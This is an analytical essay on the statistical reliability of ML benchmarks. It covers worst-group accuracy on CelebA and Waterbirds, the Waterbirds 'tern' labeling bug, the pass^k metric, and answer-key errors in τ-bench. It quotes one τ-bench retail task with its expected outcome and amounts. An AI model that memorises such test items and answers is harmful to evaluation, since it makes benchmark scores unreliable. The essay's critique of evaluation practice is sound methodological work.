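Luck also affects the best score when many teams report results on the same test set, which has only 180 photographs of blond men. If 20 teams each publish a method with a true accuracy of 85% on this group, the best will score about 90% on average, or 88.5% if the noise in their scores correlates at 0.5. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) lists CelebA results for ten methods. Seven of them score between 88.8% and 91.0%, a range of about four photographs, or one standard error. Averaging over several training runs makes the scores look more precise,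 but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from testing every run on the same 180 photographs.

### Mislabeled birds in Waterbirds

The top scores on Waterbirds were close together partly because of a programming error. The script that built the dataset searched for waterbird names such as "tern" anywhere in a species name. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) explains that the script therefore matched the "tern" in "Western" and labeled the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds. It mislabeled the Eastern Towhee for the same reason. Group sizes in the original and corrected data imply that about 180 of the 2,663 birds labeled as waterbirds, or 7%, are landbirds.

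If the labeling errors are spread evenly, a model that recognized every bird correctly would score about 93% on the two waterbird groups. Most leading methods scored around 90%. A model could exceed 93% only by learning from the training images to label meadowlarks as waterbirds, so at the top of the ranking the score partly rewarded reproducing those errors.

Jo and colleagues corrected the labels and retrained the models. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%, and their own method's rose from 90.8% to 95.1%. Their method's lead grew from 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points, which is still about one standard error for a group of 642 images.

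Researchers had documented the error by 2022, but *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still lists all three landbirds as waterbirds.

### Test-set reuse or narrow benchmarks

A method can do well on a benchmark and badly elsewhere because of test-set reuse or because the benchmark covers only a narrow version of the problem. Testing on new images from the same source would distinguish these causes, as it did for ImageNet, but none of these studies collected any, so none shows that reuse is the cause. Reuse could still be a cause, since CelebA's group of blond men is about as small as the test sets in the Kaggle competitions with the clearest overfitting.

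The evidence for narrowness is stronger. Jo and colleagues changed the images inside the smallest group while keeping the groups themselves. In their version of CelebA, the blond men in the training data never wear glasses and those in the test data always do. They trained four existing methods and their own with three seeds each:

| Method | Worst group, original CelebA | Worst group, shifted CelebA |
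|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| LISA, which trains on blends of images | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| PDE, which starts from balanced groups and adds data in stages | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4% | 72.1% |

PDE had the highest score on the original data but lost 34.7 points on the shifted data. Its score on the shifted data varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points over the three runs, but every method lost at least 18 points. Jo and colleagues' method lost the least. It trains on slightly altered versions of the network's internal features and alters them more for smaller groups. Jo and colleagues designed the shift that their method was meant to handle, so its smaller loss is weaker evidence than the drop across all methods.

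Reuse of the old test set can't explain the drop by itself, because even a method never tuned on CelebA could fail on men with glasses if its training data included none. The experiment shows that high worst-group accuracy guarantees little about a part of that group missing from the training data. The size of the drop depends on the change, though. When Jo and colleagues put only waterfowl such as mallards in the smallest Waterbirds training group and only seabirds in the test group, group DRO scored 91.7%, just 2.4 points below its result on the corrected original.

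Worst-group accuracy also doesn't measure precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are correct. Yang and colleagues found that on several datasets, methods with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision. For example, CelebA's test set has 180 blond men and 7,535 other men. Suppose one model correctly labels 74 of the blond men and wrongly labels 0.5% of the others as blond. Its accuracy on blond men is 41%, and its precision among men is 66%. A second model correctly labels 162 of the blond men but wrongly labels 5% of the others, or 377 people, as blond. Its accuracy is at least 90% on both groups of men, but its precision among men is only 30%.

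The trade-off is a limit of the metric rather than a sign of reuse of the test set, because new test images would show it too. In medical screening, the second model would raise many false alarms. Yang and colleagues give chest X-rays as an example where this matters.

Disagreement between benchmarks is harder to interpret. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared how methods ranked on eight benchmarks, starting from results published by Yang and colleagues. Rankings on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly. Rankings on Waterbirds and NICO++, a collection of everyday images, were negatively correlated, and last-layer retraining, the best method on Waterbirds, was second-worst on NICO++.

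Some of this disagreement may be noise. NICO++ has 60 classes and six attributes, giving up to 360 groups with an average of 49 test images each. In one set of results from Yang and colleagues, two methods scored exactly 25.0% and 33.3% on it, with no variation over three seeds, which suggests that the score depended on a few images. In the same results, where no method had group labels, last-layer retraining came first on both Waterbirds and NICO++.

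Bell and colleagues looked for a systematic cause. They measured how much a misleading pattern adds to a benchmark's difficulty:

K = log [P(correct labels of the worst group | balanced model) / P(correct labels of the worst group | ordinary model)]

The balanced model gives each training example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. K is high when balancing helps the worst group a lot. It was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so the misleading pattern is not the main difficulty in NICO++. The paper then set three requirements for a valid benchmark: ordinary training must do worse on some groups than on others, different methods must get different scores, and benchmarks with similar K must rank methods similarly. ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds, failed all three. MultiNLI, where group DRO had shown its clearest advantage, failed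 the last one.

They suggest that users measure K on their own data and adopt the best method from the benchmark with the closest value. In a trial on eight datasets, this improved worst-group accuracy by an average of only 0.3 points compared with using group DRO on all eight. Group DRO and simple balancing were among the few methods that did consistently well across benchmarks. The disagreement could come from real differences between datasets, from small groups, or from years of tuning on Waterbirds, and this comparison doesn't show which.

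### Three seeds in 2026

Small samples remain common. In *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) trained a second network to recognize the misleading feature, such as the background, and penalized the main network for relying on the same parts of an image. They screened 22 variants by worst-group accuracy on Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, chose five for full evaluation, searched 20 combinations of settings, and reported means over three seeds.

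Their best variant scored 87.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 86.0% for group DRO. The five variants averaged 86.1%, so the reported advantage depends on the variant chosen. Ordinary training scored 23.7%, with a standard deviation of 21.1 points. Their version of the dataset differs from the standard one, but Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5%, and the gap is large enough that the baseline may have been poorly tuned.

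The largest gain was on a set of generated dog pictures with changing backgrounds, where the best variant scored 66.3% (standard deviation 8.7 points) and the strongest rival 55.4% (9.3 points). The other four variants ranged from 38.0% to 64.3%. With three seeds each, the standard error of the difference is about 7.4 points, so the 10.9-point gap is only about 1.5 standard errors. The method may well help on this test, but three seeds are too few to show it.

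### Retraining only the last layer

The competition also led to the useful discovery that a network can learn to recognize birds and still rely on the background (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*). An ordinary network trained on their version of Waterbirds scored 73.8% on the worst group. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain gray, the same network scored 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against gray. The ordinary network's last layer, which turns the detected features into an answer, gave too much weight to the background.

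Their method, deep feature reweighting, follows from this:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Retrain that layer on a small set of held-out examples with equal numbers from each group.

The last step is a simple logistic regression. The method matched or beat the leading methods on standard benchmarks with a fraction of the computation. It was also useful beyond the small datasets that had inspired it. A few minutes of training on one graphics processor made large ImageNet models rely less on backgrounds and textures.

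In an independent test by Yang and colleagues, last-layer retraining without any group labels had the highest average worst-group accuracy over 12 datasets, at 66.2%, compared with 59.9% for ordinary training. A method that minimizes the CVaR of the loss averaged 57.8%. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, last-layer retraining raised the worst-group score from 41.7% to 75.8%, although the score doesn't measure how many additional false alarms this caused. It brought no improvement on two other medical datasets.

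They sorted the datasets by their main problem and retrained the last layer with balanced data to find out where such methods help. Worst-group accuracy rose by 8.1 points where the problem was a misleading pattern and by 11.9 points where some classes were rare. It did not change where certain attributes were rare, and it fell by 0.4 points where the test data contained attributes missing from the training data. In the last case, the network may never have learned the features it needs, and retraining the last layer cannot add them.

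## The pass^k score for agents, introduced in 2024

An ordinary image classifier gives the same answer each time it sees the same photograph, so one pass through the test set is enough to measure its worst-group accuracy. A language-model agent, however, may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. To measure this, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k trials of a task succeed. The researchers all worked at Sierra, which sells such agents.

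### How τ-bench tests an agent

The benchmark has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set in an airline. In each trial, the agent talks with a customer simulated by GPT-4, which follows an instruction that the agent can't see. The instruction sets the customer's identity, wishes and preferences. The agent has tools that read or change a database of orders or reservations, and a written policy that it must follow. The software enforces some of the rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply other rules itself, such as the baggage allowance for each type of membership.

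In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves more money and wants to know both amounts. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order, so the agent should process the return and tell her both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64.

A program grades the trial by comparing the final database with the one outcome that the policy and the customer's wishes allow. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any required information, here the two amounts. The agent can word its messages as it likes and look up as many records as it needs, within a limit of 30 actions. This grading is fast and needs no human judge, but it misses violations that don't affect the final database. For example, an agent that returns the bottle without first asking the customer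 to confirm breaks the policy but still passes.

Grading by the final state works only if each task has a single correct outcome. If an instruction doesn't say how the customer wants to pay, the simulated user may choose differently in each trial, and a correct agent will sometimes fail. To find and fix such gaps, Yao and colleagues ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on each draft task, read the conversations and revised the instruction. They ran every retail task at least 40 times and checked those with little or no success. They acknowledge that using one model's conversations to refine the tasks may have introduced some bias.

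### Pass^k and pass@k

Code generation researchers already used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. It suits programming because a developer can test several programs and keep one that works. A customer-service agent usually gets one chance with each customer, so Yao and colleagues proposed counting only tasks on which every trial succeeds.

If θ is the agent's chance of success in one trial of a given task, and trials are independent, the two scores are

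pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − θ)^k

pass^k = the average over tasks of θ^k

Pass@k and pass^k both equal the average success rate at k = 1. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls toward the share of tasks that the agent never fails.

The true θ is unknown and has to be estimated from n trials, of which c succeeded. For n of at least k, the unbiased estimate for one task is

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

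where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n trials. The reasoning is short. Any particular set of k trials has a chance of θ^k of containing only successes. The share of all possible sets that contain only successes therefore also has an expected value of θ^k. There are C(n, k) sets in total, and C(c, k) of them contain only successes. With three successes in four trials and k = 2, for example, there are six pairs of trials, three of which contain no failure, so the estimate is 50%. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). Averaging the worst seed over every possible group of five runs, as described earlier for reinforcement learning, uses the same idea.

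When n equals k, the estimate for a task is 1 if every trial succeeded and 0 otherwise, so pass^k is the share of tasks on which every trial succeeded. This is a common way to report it. For example, Gu, Han and Zhou (2026) ran each task four times and reported pass^4 in *WRIT*, which presents a method for generating training conversations.

### The first results and uneven task difficulty

The best agent Yao and colleagues tested, which used GPT-4o, succeeded in 61.2% of retail trials and 35.2% of airline trials. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rates were 20.0% and 10.8%. GPT-4o's pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%, so Yao and colleagues concluded that such agents were far too inconsistent for real use.

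How much of that low figure comes from inconsistency depends on how difficulty is spread across the tasks. The four agents below are hypothetical, and the first two behave like systems A and B from the opening example:

| Agent | Average success | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 80% | 41% | 17% |
| Always solves 80% of tasks, never the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 61.2% chance on every task | 61% | 14% | 2% |
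| Always solves 24% of tasks, 49% chance on the rest | 61% | 28% | 24% |

An agent with GPT-4o's average success rate could have a pass^8 anywhere from 2%, if all tasks were equally hard for it, to 61%, if it always solved the same tasks. Most of the reported figure of nearly 25% therefore comes from tasks that GPT-4o solved almost every time. The last row shows one mix of tasks that would produce such a result. The real mix was surely smoother, since the success rates that Yao and colleagues plotted for GPT-4 Turbo covered the whole range from near 0% to near 100%.

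The pass^k score depends on both the agent and the task list. If the organizer replaced some medium-difficulty tasks with equal numbers of very easy and impossible ones, pass^8 could rise while the average stayed the same, even with no change in the agent. Comparing pass^8 across benchmarks is therefore even less informative than comparing averages.

Which of two agents ranks higher can also depend on k. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of solving each task, while another always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest. The first agent scores higher at k = 3 (73% to 70%) but lower at k = 4 (66% to 70%). No single k is right for customer service in general, so a leaderboard has to fix k in advance.

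*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates the two influences with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks. The rest comes from the agent behaving differently on the same task. For pass/fail results with an average of p, the intraclass correlation follows from pass^2:

intraclass correlation = (pass^2 − p²) / (p(1 − p))

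This measure of consistency is 0 for the agent in the first row of the table, 1 for the second and about 0.2 for the fourth. It treats successes and failures alike, so an agent that always solves half the tasks and always fails the other half scores 1. Readers also need the average success rate to know whether a consistent agent performs well.

Pass^8 gives the chance that eight customers in a row will all be satisfied only if all eight bring the same request, a condition that descriptions of the score often omit. If each customer brings a task drawn at random from the benchmark, the chance that all eight succeed is the average success rate to the eighth power. For GPT-4o on the retail tasks, that is 2%, less than a tenth of its pass^8 score of near 25%.

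### How noisy the score is

The estimate for a single task jumps sharply with each success. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 80% on a task, so its true pass^8 there is 17%, and it makes ten trials:

| Successes in ten trials | Chance of this result | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 | Plug-in estimate, (c/n)^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% | 43% |
| 8 | 30% | 2% | 17% |
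| 7 | 20% | 0% | 6% |
| 6 or fewer | 12% | 0% | 2% or less |

The unbiased estimates average to 17%, as they should, but only the estimate for nine successes is close to 17%. They make sense only when averaged over many tasks. In *AgentWorld*, a framework for testing agents with simulated personalities, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) interpret the 2.2% estimate from eight successes in ten trials as the actual chance of eight good experiences in a row. That chance is 17% if the agent's true success rate is 80%. A single trial can change the score a lot. In their own experiments on a refund task, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 trials with some simulated customers and 15 of 16 with others, which gave pass^8 scores of 23% and 50%.

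Averaging over tasks reduces this noise, but benchmarks for agents have few tasks. With eight trials per task, each task contributes either 1 or 0 to pass^8, so the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion applies. At a pass^8 of 25%, the standard error is 4.0 points for τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, 6.1 points for its 50 airline tasks and 8.5 points for a subset of 26. If two agents near 25% on 50 tasks had uncorrelated results, their scores would have to differ by about 17 points to be statistically significant. Among 20 equally good agents at this level with independent noise, the highest score on 50 tasks would be about 11 points above their true pass^8.

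The average success rate is a more precise estimate than pass^8. For the agent in the last row of the earlier table, the same 400 trials on 50 tasks would give an average of 61% with a standard error of 3.8 points. Its pass^8 is less than half as large and has a standard error of 6.1 points.

More trials would help some agents more than others. If an agent either always solves a task or fails often enough that eight successes in a row are very unlikely, eight trials are enough to show which. For the agent in the last row, even unlimited trials would only reduce the standard error of pass^8 from 6.1 to 6.0 points, because the remaining error comes from the choice of tasks. For an agent with an 80% chance on every task, eight trials give a standard error of 5.3 points, and more trials would reduce it toward zero.

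Experiments by Gu and colleagues show that score differences on small subsets of tasks can be hard to distinguish from chance. On 164 retail and airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a small model trained with their method reached a pass^4 of 45.7%, against 33.5% for the best alternative. That is a difference of 20 tasks, or about 2.3 standard errors. On the 20 airline tasks that required the most searching, the scores were 40% and 25%, a difference of three tasks, or about one standard error.

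### The plug-in estimate

Many people calculate pass^k by raising the observed success rate to the power k. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), an online explainer, defines it this way and gives the example of an agent with a 70% success rate and a pass^3 of 34.3%. This formula overstates pass^k when applied to each task separately, because a lucky run of successes raises the estimate by more than an equally unlucky run lowers it. In the ten-trial example, the formula's estimates average 29%, while the true value is 17%. When applied to the average success rate over all tasks, the formula tends to understate pass^k because it treats every task as equally hard. It would have given 2% for GPT-4o.

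The bias is easiest to see when k equals the number of trials. If an agent succeeds in 19 of 20 trials, the plug-in estimate at k = 20 is 36%, but the unbiased estimate is zero because one of the trials failed.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports the biased plug-in estimate for a benchmark of business tasks with 20 trials each, because the unbiased estimate is zero whenever an agent has fewer than k successes. When k is 20, the unbiased estimate therefore can't distinguish an agent that succeeded 15 times from one that never did. But the average success rate already shows that difference, and the plug-in estimate makes the reliability score too high. GPT-5.4 has a pass^20 of 30.6% by the plug-in formula, although it passed all 20 trials on only 128 of the 507 tasks, or 25%.

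Pass^k has no unbiased estimate when there are fewer than k trials per task. For this case, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, assume that success rates across tasks follow a mixture of Beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit the mixture to the counts of successes, and the fitted curve gives pass^k for any k. They tested this on 104 combinations of models and benchmarks with 80 recorded trials per task, estimating pass^60 from only ten of those trials. The plug-in estimate differed from the value computed from all 80 trials by 12 points on average, and the mixture's estimate differed by 5.

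They still recommend the unbiased estimate when there are at least k trials, because it was more accurate than the model in all of their comparisons with that many trials. On a small benchmark of 30 tasks with five trials each, the model's 95% confidence intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide. They used data from mathematics and science questions, so they did not test the model's accuracy for agents.

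### Comparing two agents

A common mistake in calculating error margins is to treat every trial as independent. For the agent in the last row of the earlier table, the average has a standard error of 3.8 points because the 400 trials come from only 50 tasks. Treating the trials as independent would understate it as 2.4 points.

Resampling by task avoids this. It works like the bootstrap described earlier for reinforcement learning, except that the researcher redraws whole tasks, each with all its trials, instead of single runs. To compare two agents, the researcher draws the same tasks for both in each resample and records the difference between their scores.

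Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, apply two older paired tests to agents that operate a desktop computer. They ran each task three times in each setting. McNemar's test looks only at tasks whose status changed. If b tasks went from having at least one failure to a perfect record and c tasks went the other way, the test computes

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

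and a result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 15 gains and 5 losses, it is 5.0. Some changes of status are pure chance, since an agent with an 80% success rate on a task has only a 51% chance of three successes in a row. But if nothing has really changed, gains and losses should be about equally common, and the test measures how far they depart from that.

McNemar's test ignores a task that improves from one success to two. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test counts such changes. It ranks the changes in the number of successes on each task by size, then compares the ranks of the gains with those of the losses. The two tests can disagree. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the task instructions to be clearer, the Kimi 2.5 model's pass^3 rose from 35.7% to 38.2%, a net gain of nine tasks, which was not significant by McNemar's test. The average number of successes per task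 rose by 0.14 out of three, which was significant by the Wilcoxon test. The model probably did improve, but few additional tasks reached the three successes out of three that pass^3 requires.

### Small random faults become large ones

Suppose the test fails a correct agent in a random 2% of trials, for instance because a server times out or the simulated user misstates an order number. The best possible average is then 98%. The best possible pass^8 is 0.98^8, or 85%, and the best possible pass^20 is 67%.

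The effect grows as agents improve. If an agent has the same success rate on every task, losing one percentage point of it lowers pass^8 by the following amounts:

| Success rate per trial | pass^8 | pass^8 after losing one point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0.2 points |
| 80% | 16.8% | 15.2% | 1.6 points |
| 90% | 43.0% | 39.4% | 3.7 points |
| 95% | 66.3% | 61.0% | 5.4 points |
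| 99% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 7.2 points |

A fault rate of one or two percent made little difference for GPT-4o on most tasks in 2024. When agents succeed close to 95% of the time, a similar rate could easily determine which of two agents ranks first.

The same magnification applies to sampling noise. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, a study of how to track a model's progress during training, derived an approximate variance for the estimate of pass@k on one task. Exchanging success and failure in their formula gives the one for pass^k:

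Var ≈ k² · θ^(2(k−1)) · θ(1 − θ) / n

The last part, θ(1 − θ)/n, is the variance of the ordinary success rate. At k = 8, the factor in front of it is above 1 when θ is above 74%, so pass^8 is noisier than the success rate on tasks the agent usually solves. At θ = 95%, its standard error is about 5.6 times as large. Pass@8, by contrast, has almost no noise on such tasks. Wang and colleagues recommend pass@k partly for its stability, but that argument does not apply to pass^k for good agents.

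Pass^k does not magnify faults that affect the same tasks every time. If 2% of tasks are impossible, both pass^8 and the average score are capped at 98%. The effect of benchmark errors on pass^k therefore depends on whether they occur at random. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed GPT-4o conversations from a single run of the 115 retail tasks and attributed four of the failures to typing errors or ambiguities in the customer's instruction. If those four tasks would have failed every time, they limited pass^8 to 96.5%. If errors like these instead affected 3.5% of trials at random, the limit was 75%. Yao and colleagues corrected the four instructions, but other researchers later found more errors in the benchmark.

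An ambiguous instruction can cause random failures, and so can a simulated user that invents facts. Li, Ko and colleagues had two language models check more than 9,000 conversations from their benchmark. The models flagged about 10% of the conversations as containing at least one customer message that the instruction didn't support. That figure probably overstates the problem, since human reviewers often disagreed with the flags, and an invented detail doesn't always cause a failure.

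There is also some disagreement about what counts as a fault. In one τ-bench task, the simulated customer accepts a lamp the agent recommends without checking that it meets the customer's own wishes. Yao and colleagues point out that real customers do this too, and that a good agent should handle them. That is a reasonable defense of the average score, but it means that reliability as measured by pass^k depends partly on how erratic the model playing the customer is, and replacing that model could change the score considerably.

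### Whether the trials are independent

Reading pass^k as θ^k assumes that trials of the same task are independent, given θ. If they tend to succeed or fail together, pass^k is higher. Suppose an otherwise perfect agent relies on a service that is down 5% of the time, so that its average success rate is 95% however the trials are scheduled. If the organizer runs all eight trials of each task within a few minutes, nearly every task will have either eight successes or eight failures, and pass^8 will be about 95%. If the organizer spreads the trials over several weeks, pass^8 will be about 66%.

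Caching can have the same effect. If the software reuses the model's stored replies when it receives the same input, later trials may just replay the first one. In the extreme case, all eight trials are identical, and an agent with an average of 61% also has a pass^8 of 61%. Sharing a database between trials can have the opposite effect. If the agent cancels an order in the first trial, that order is no longer there to cancel in the second, and a correct agent will fail. Li, Ko and colleagues therefore give every trial its own copy of the database and tools.

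In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls a model's randomness, to 0 for the agent and 1 for the simulated user. The simulated user therefore phrases the same request differently each time, and pass^k mainly measures whether the agent can handle those differences. If both temperatures were 0, the conversations would be much more alike, and pass^k would measure little beyond the average success rate. The conversations might still differ, since GPT-4o's results on ComtradeBench varied even at temperature 0. One reason is that a server processes many requests together, and small rounding differences between batches can change a word.

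Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed both sources of randomness from three smaller models by combining temperature 0 with software whose results don't depend on the batch:

| Model | Average, normal sampling | Average, deterministic | pass^3, normal sampling | pass^3, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% | 29.3% | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 25.9% | 12.5% | 18.0% |
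| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% | 29.0% | 15.2% | 20.5% |

If the runs had been identical, pass^3 would have equaled the average in the deterministic columns. It stayed well below the average in all three cases, presumably because the computer's screen still differed slightly between runs, for example in timing, and a small early difference can change the agent's later actions. Qwen became less reliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that a model without randomness may be less able to adapt to small changes.

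They also tested larger models with cosmetic changes to the environment. One run used the normal environment and two used altered versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, a significant drop, while its average fell only from 70.2% to 67.5%. GPT-5's pass^3 fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which was not significant, and Kimi's hardly changed. Repeating a task under identical conditions can therefore overstate how reliably an agent would perform it on other people's computers.

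## τ-bench as a public leaderboard, 2024 to 2026

Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, published pass^k scores from the start, listing pass^1 to pass^4 for each agent on *tau-bench*, the page for the original software. But over the next two years, most public comparisons used only pass^1, the average success rate. Auditors also found faults in the tasks, and some of these faults distort pass^k much more than pass^1.

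### Three versions of the benchmark

In the original τ-bench, only the agent can change anything. That works for an online shop but not for technical support, where the customer often has to do something to a device. τ²-bench (dated June 10, 2025, by Barres, one of its maintainers) added a telecom domain in which the simulated user also has tools. The agent can change the customer's account, while the user checks the phone's signal or turns off airplane mode when the agent asks. According to the wiki article *Τ-bench*, the developers combined 15 groups of faults and repairs into 2,285 possible tasks and selected 114. They kept the airline and retail domains largely unchanged.

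τ³-bench followed on March 18, 2026. Sierra corrected many of the older tasks and added a voice version and a banking domain. A banking agent has to search 698 documents for the rules that apply, and some of the tools it needs appear only in those documents. Harbor's *tau3-bench*, a page for running the benchmark, counts 375 tasks in the four text domains, of which 97 are in banking.

### Most comparisons use pass^1

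Princeton researchers ran a separate leaderboard for the airline tasks, *TAU-bench Airline*. Each of its 26 entries had a single run, so nobody could calculate pass^k from it for k above 1. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, cited an index by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis that included τ²-bench's telecom tasks as one of ten components. Sierra itself continued to report pass^4 next to pass^1, as did some academic papers, such as *WRIT* by Gu and colleagues, but developers rarely competed on pass^k.

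The banking domain has the most room for improvement. The table combines results from Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* with the top three from Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*:

| Model | Tested by | Success rate | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (best at launch, March 2026) | Sierra | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 (Sierra's later leader) | Sierra | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (December 2026) | Artificial Analysis | 50.5% | not reported |
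| Grok 4.6 (December 2026) | Artificial Analysis | 50.7% | not reported |
| Qwen3.8 Max (December 2026) | Artificial Analysis | 51.3% | not reported |

Dividing pass^4 by pass^1 gives the chance that three more trials of a task succeed after one success. That chance rose from 36% for GPT-5.2 to 55% for GPT-5.5. With 97 tasks, the increase in pass^4 is about two standard errors, and Sierra also changed the search tools between the two tests, so the newer model may not account for all of the increase. The three leaders in December are within 0.8 points of one another, which is less than one task. Their order is almost no evidence of which is best, and readers can't tell which is most reliable without pass^4. Sierra had noticed at launch that some models with lower averages were much more consistent than others.

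By the usual measure, leading models have little room left to improve on the older domains. Sierra reports that they routinely exceed 80%, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench*, a database entry, marks τ²-bench as saturated. In September 2026, Sierra's *Hyper-𝜏-bench* called reliable customer service "table stakes now". Yet an agent that succeeds 85% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of only 27%. Competing on pass^8 could have kept the older tasks useful for longer if the remaining failures had been the agents' fault, but often they were not.

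### Errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) reports a manual check of every airline and retail task and lists corrections to the expected actions for 24 of the 50 airline tasks. In one of these, the answer key gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows such a certificate only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, and this customer wanted to do neither, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Another key charged for bags that should have been free, and a third had the wrong passengers' names.

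One of the 24 corrections only removes needless flight searches from the list of expected actions, which does not affect a grader that compares the final databases. Cuadron and colleagues estimated that the errors limited airline scores to about 70%, or 15 impossible tasks, and retail scores to about 92%.

They also found that 31 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions left out necessary details. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when two cards are on file and the grader accepts only one.

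The wrong keys limit both pass^1 and pass^k to about 70%, while the ambiguous instructions cause random failures, which lower pass^k more than pass^1. In the task with two credit cards, for example, a perfect agent might succeed half the time, depending on which card the simulated user chooses. Its pass^1 would then be 50% and its pass^4 about 6%.

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks and tested three models on both versions, averaging three runs:

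| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks. The original six-point gap was within the noise for 50 tasks, but GPT-5's 20-point lead over Qwen on the corrected set is much harder to attribute to chance. GPT-5 gained 34 points, and impossible tasks could explain only 30 of them, so the clearer instructions probably helped too. Cuadron and colleagues did not report pass^k, so the table doesn't show how much the random faults had lowered it.

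Sierra used this audit for τ³-bench. According to the wiki article, Sierra corrected 27 airline and 26 retail tasks, and the models it retested gained about 14 to 20 points of pass^1 on airline. Retail changes ranged from a small drop to a gain of 5.5 points. Airline results from before and after March 2026 are therefore not comparable, and an apparent improvement of 15 points may come entirely from the new answer keys.

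### Higher accuracy without higher consistency

The Princeton group removed the faulty tasks instead of repairing them. Its study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), has two companion pages with results for 13 agents: *τ-bench (airline, original)* covers all 50 tasks, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers the 26 without known faults. The averages over the 13 agents are:

| Measure | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
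|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44% | 62% |
| Calibration (how well an agent's confidence matches its results) | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Outcome consistency (whether repeated trials end the same way) | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The improvement in calibration makes sense, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. The reason consistency stayed the same is less obvious. Every published consistency figure corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 50 or 26, so the measure appears to be the share of tasks on which all trials succeeded or all failed. Removing a task that an agent always fails lowers this share, even though it raises pass^k.

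As a rough estimate, if the agents succeeded in half of their trials on tasks with mixed results, the share of tasks they never failed rose from about 20% to 38%, while the share they always failed fell from about 32% to 14%. These changes cancel out in the consistency score, but pass^k probably rose substantially. It would therefore be a mistake to take the flat consistency score as a sign that the faults had not affected reliability.

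The same figures suggest that many of the faulty tasks could be completed. On the 24 removed tasks, the agents must have succeeded in about 25% of trials and had mixed results on about half of the tasks. Some of that variation came from the agents, but it also fits the ambiguous instructions that Cuadron and colleagues found.

The clean set has only 26 tasks, so the standard error for a single agent's consistency is about 10 points. Sierra repaired the tasks instead, which keeps the sample larger.

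### An agent that does nothing

In some airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than GPT-4o's 35%, and 6% of the retail tasks.

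This fault distorts pass^k more than pass^1. An agent that does nothing gets the same result in every trial, so its airline score is 38% at any k. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task scores 42 points higher on pass^1, but only 3 points higher on pass^4, and on pass^5 it scores lower, 33% to 38%.

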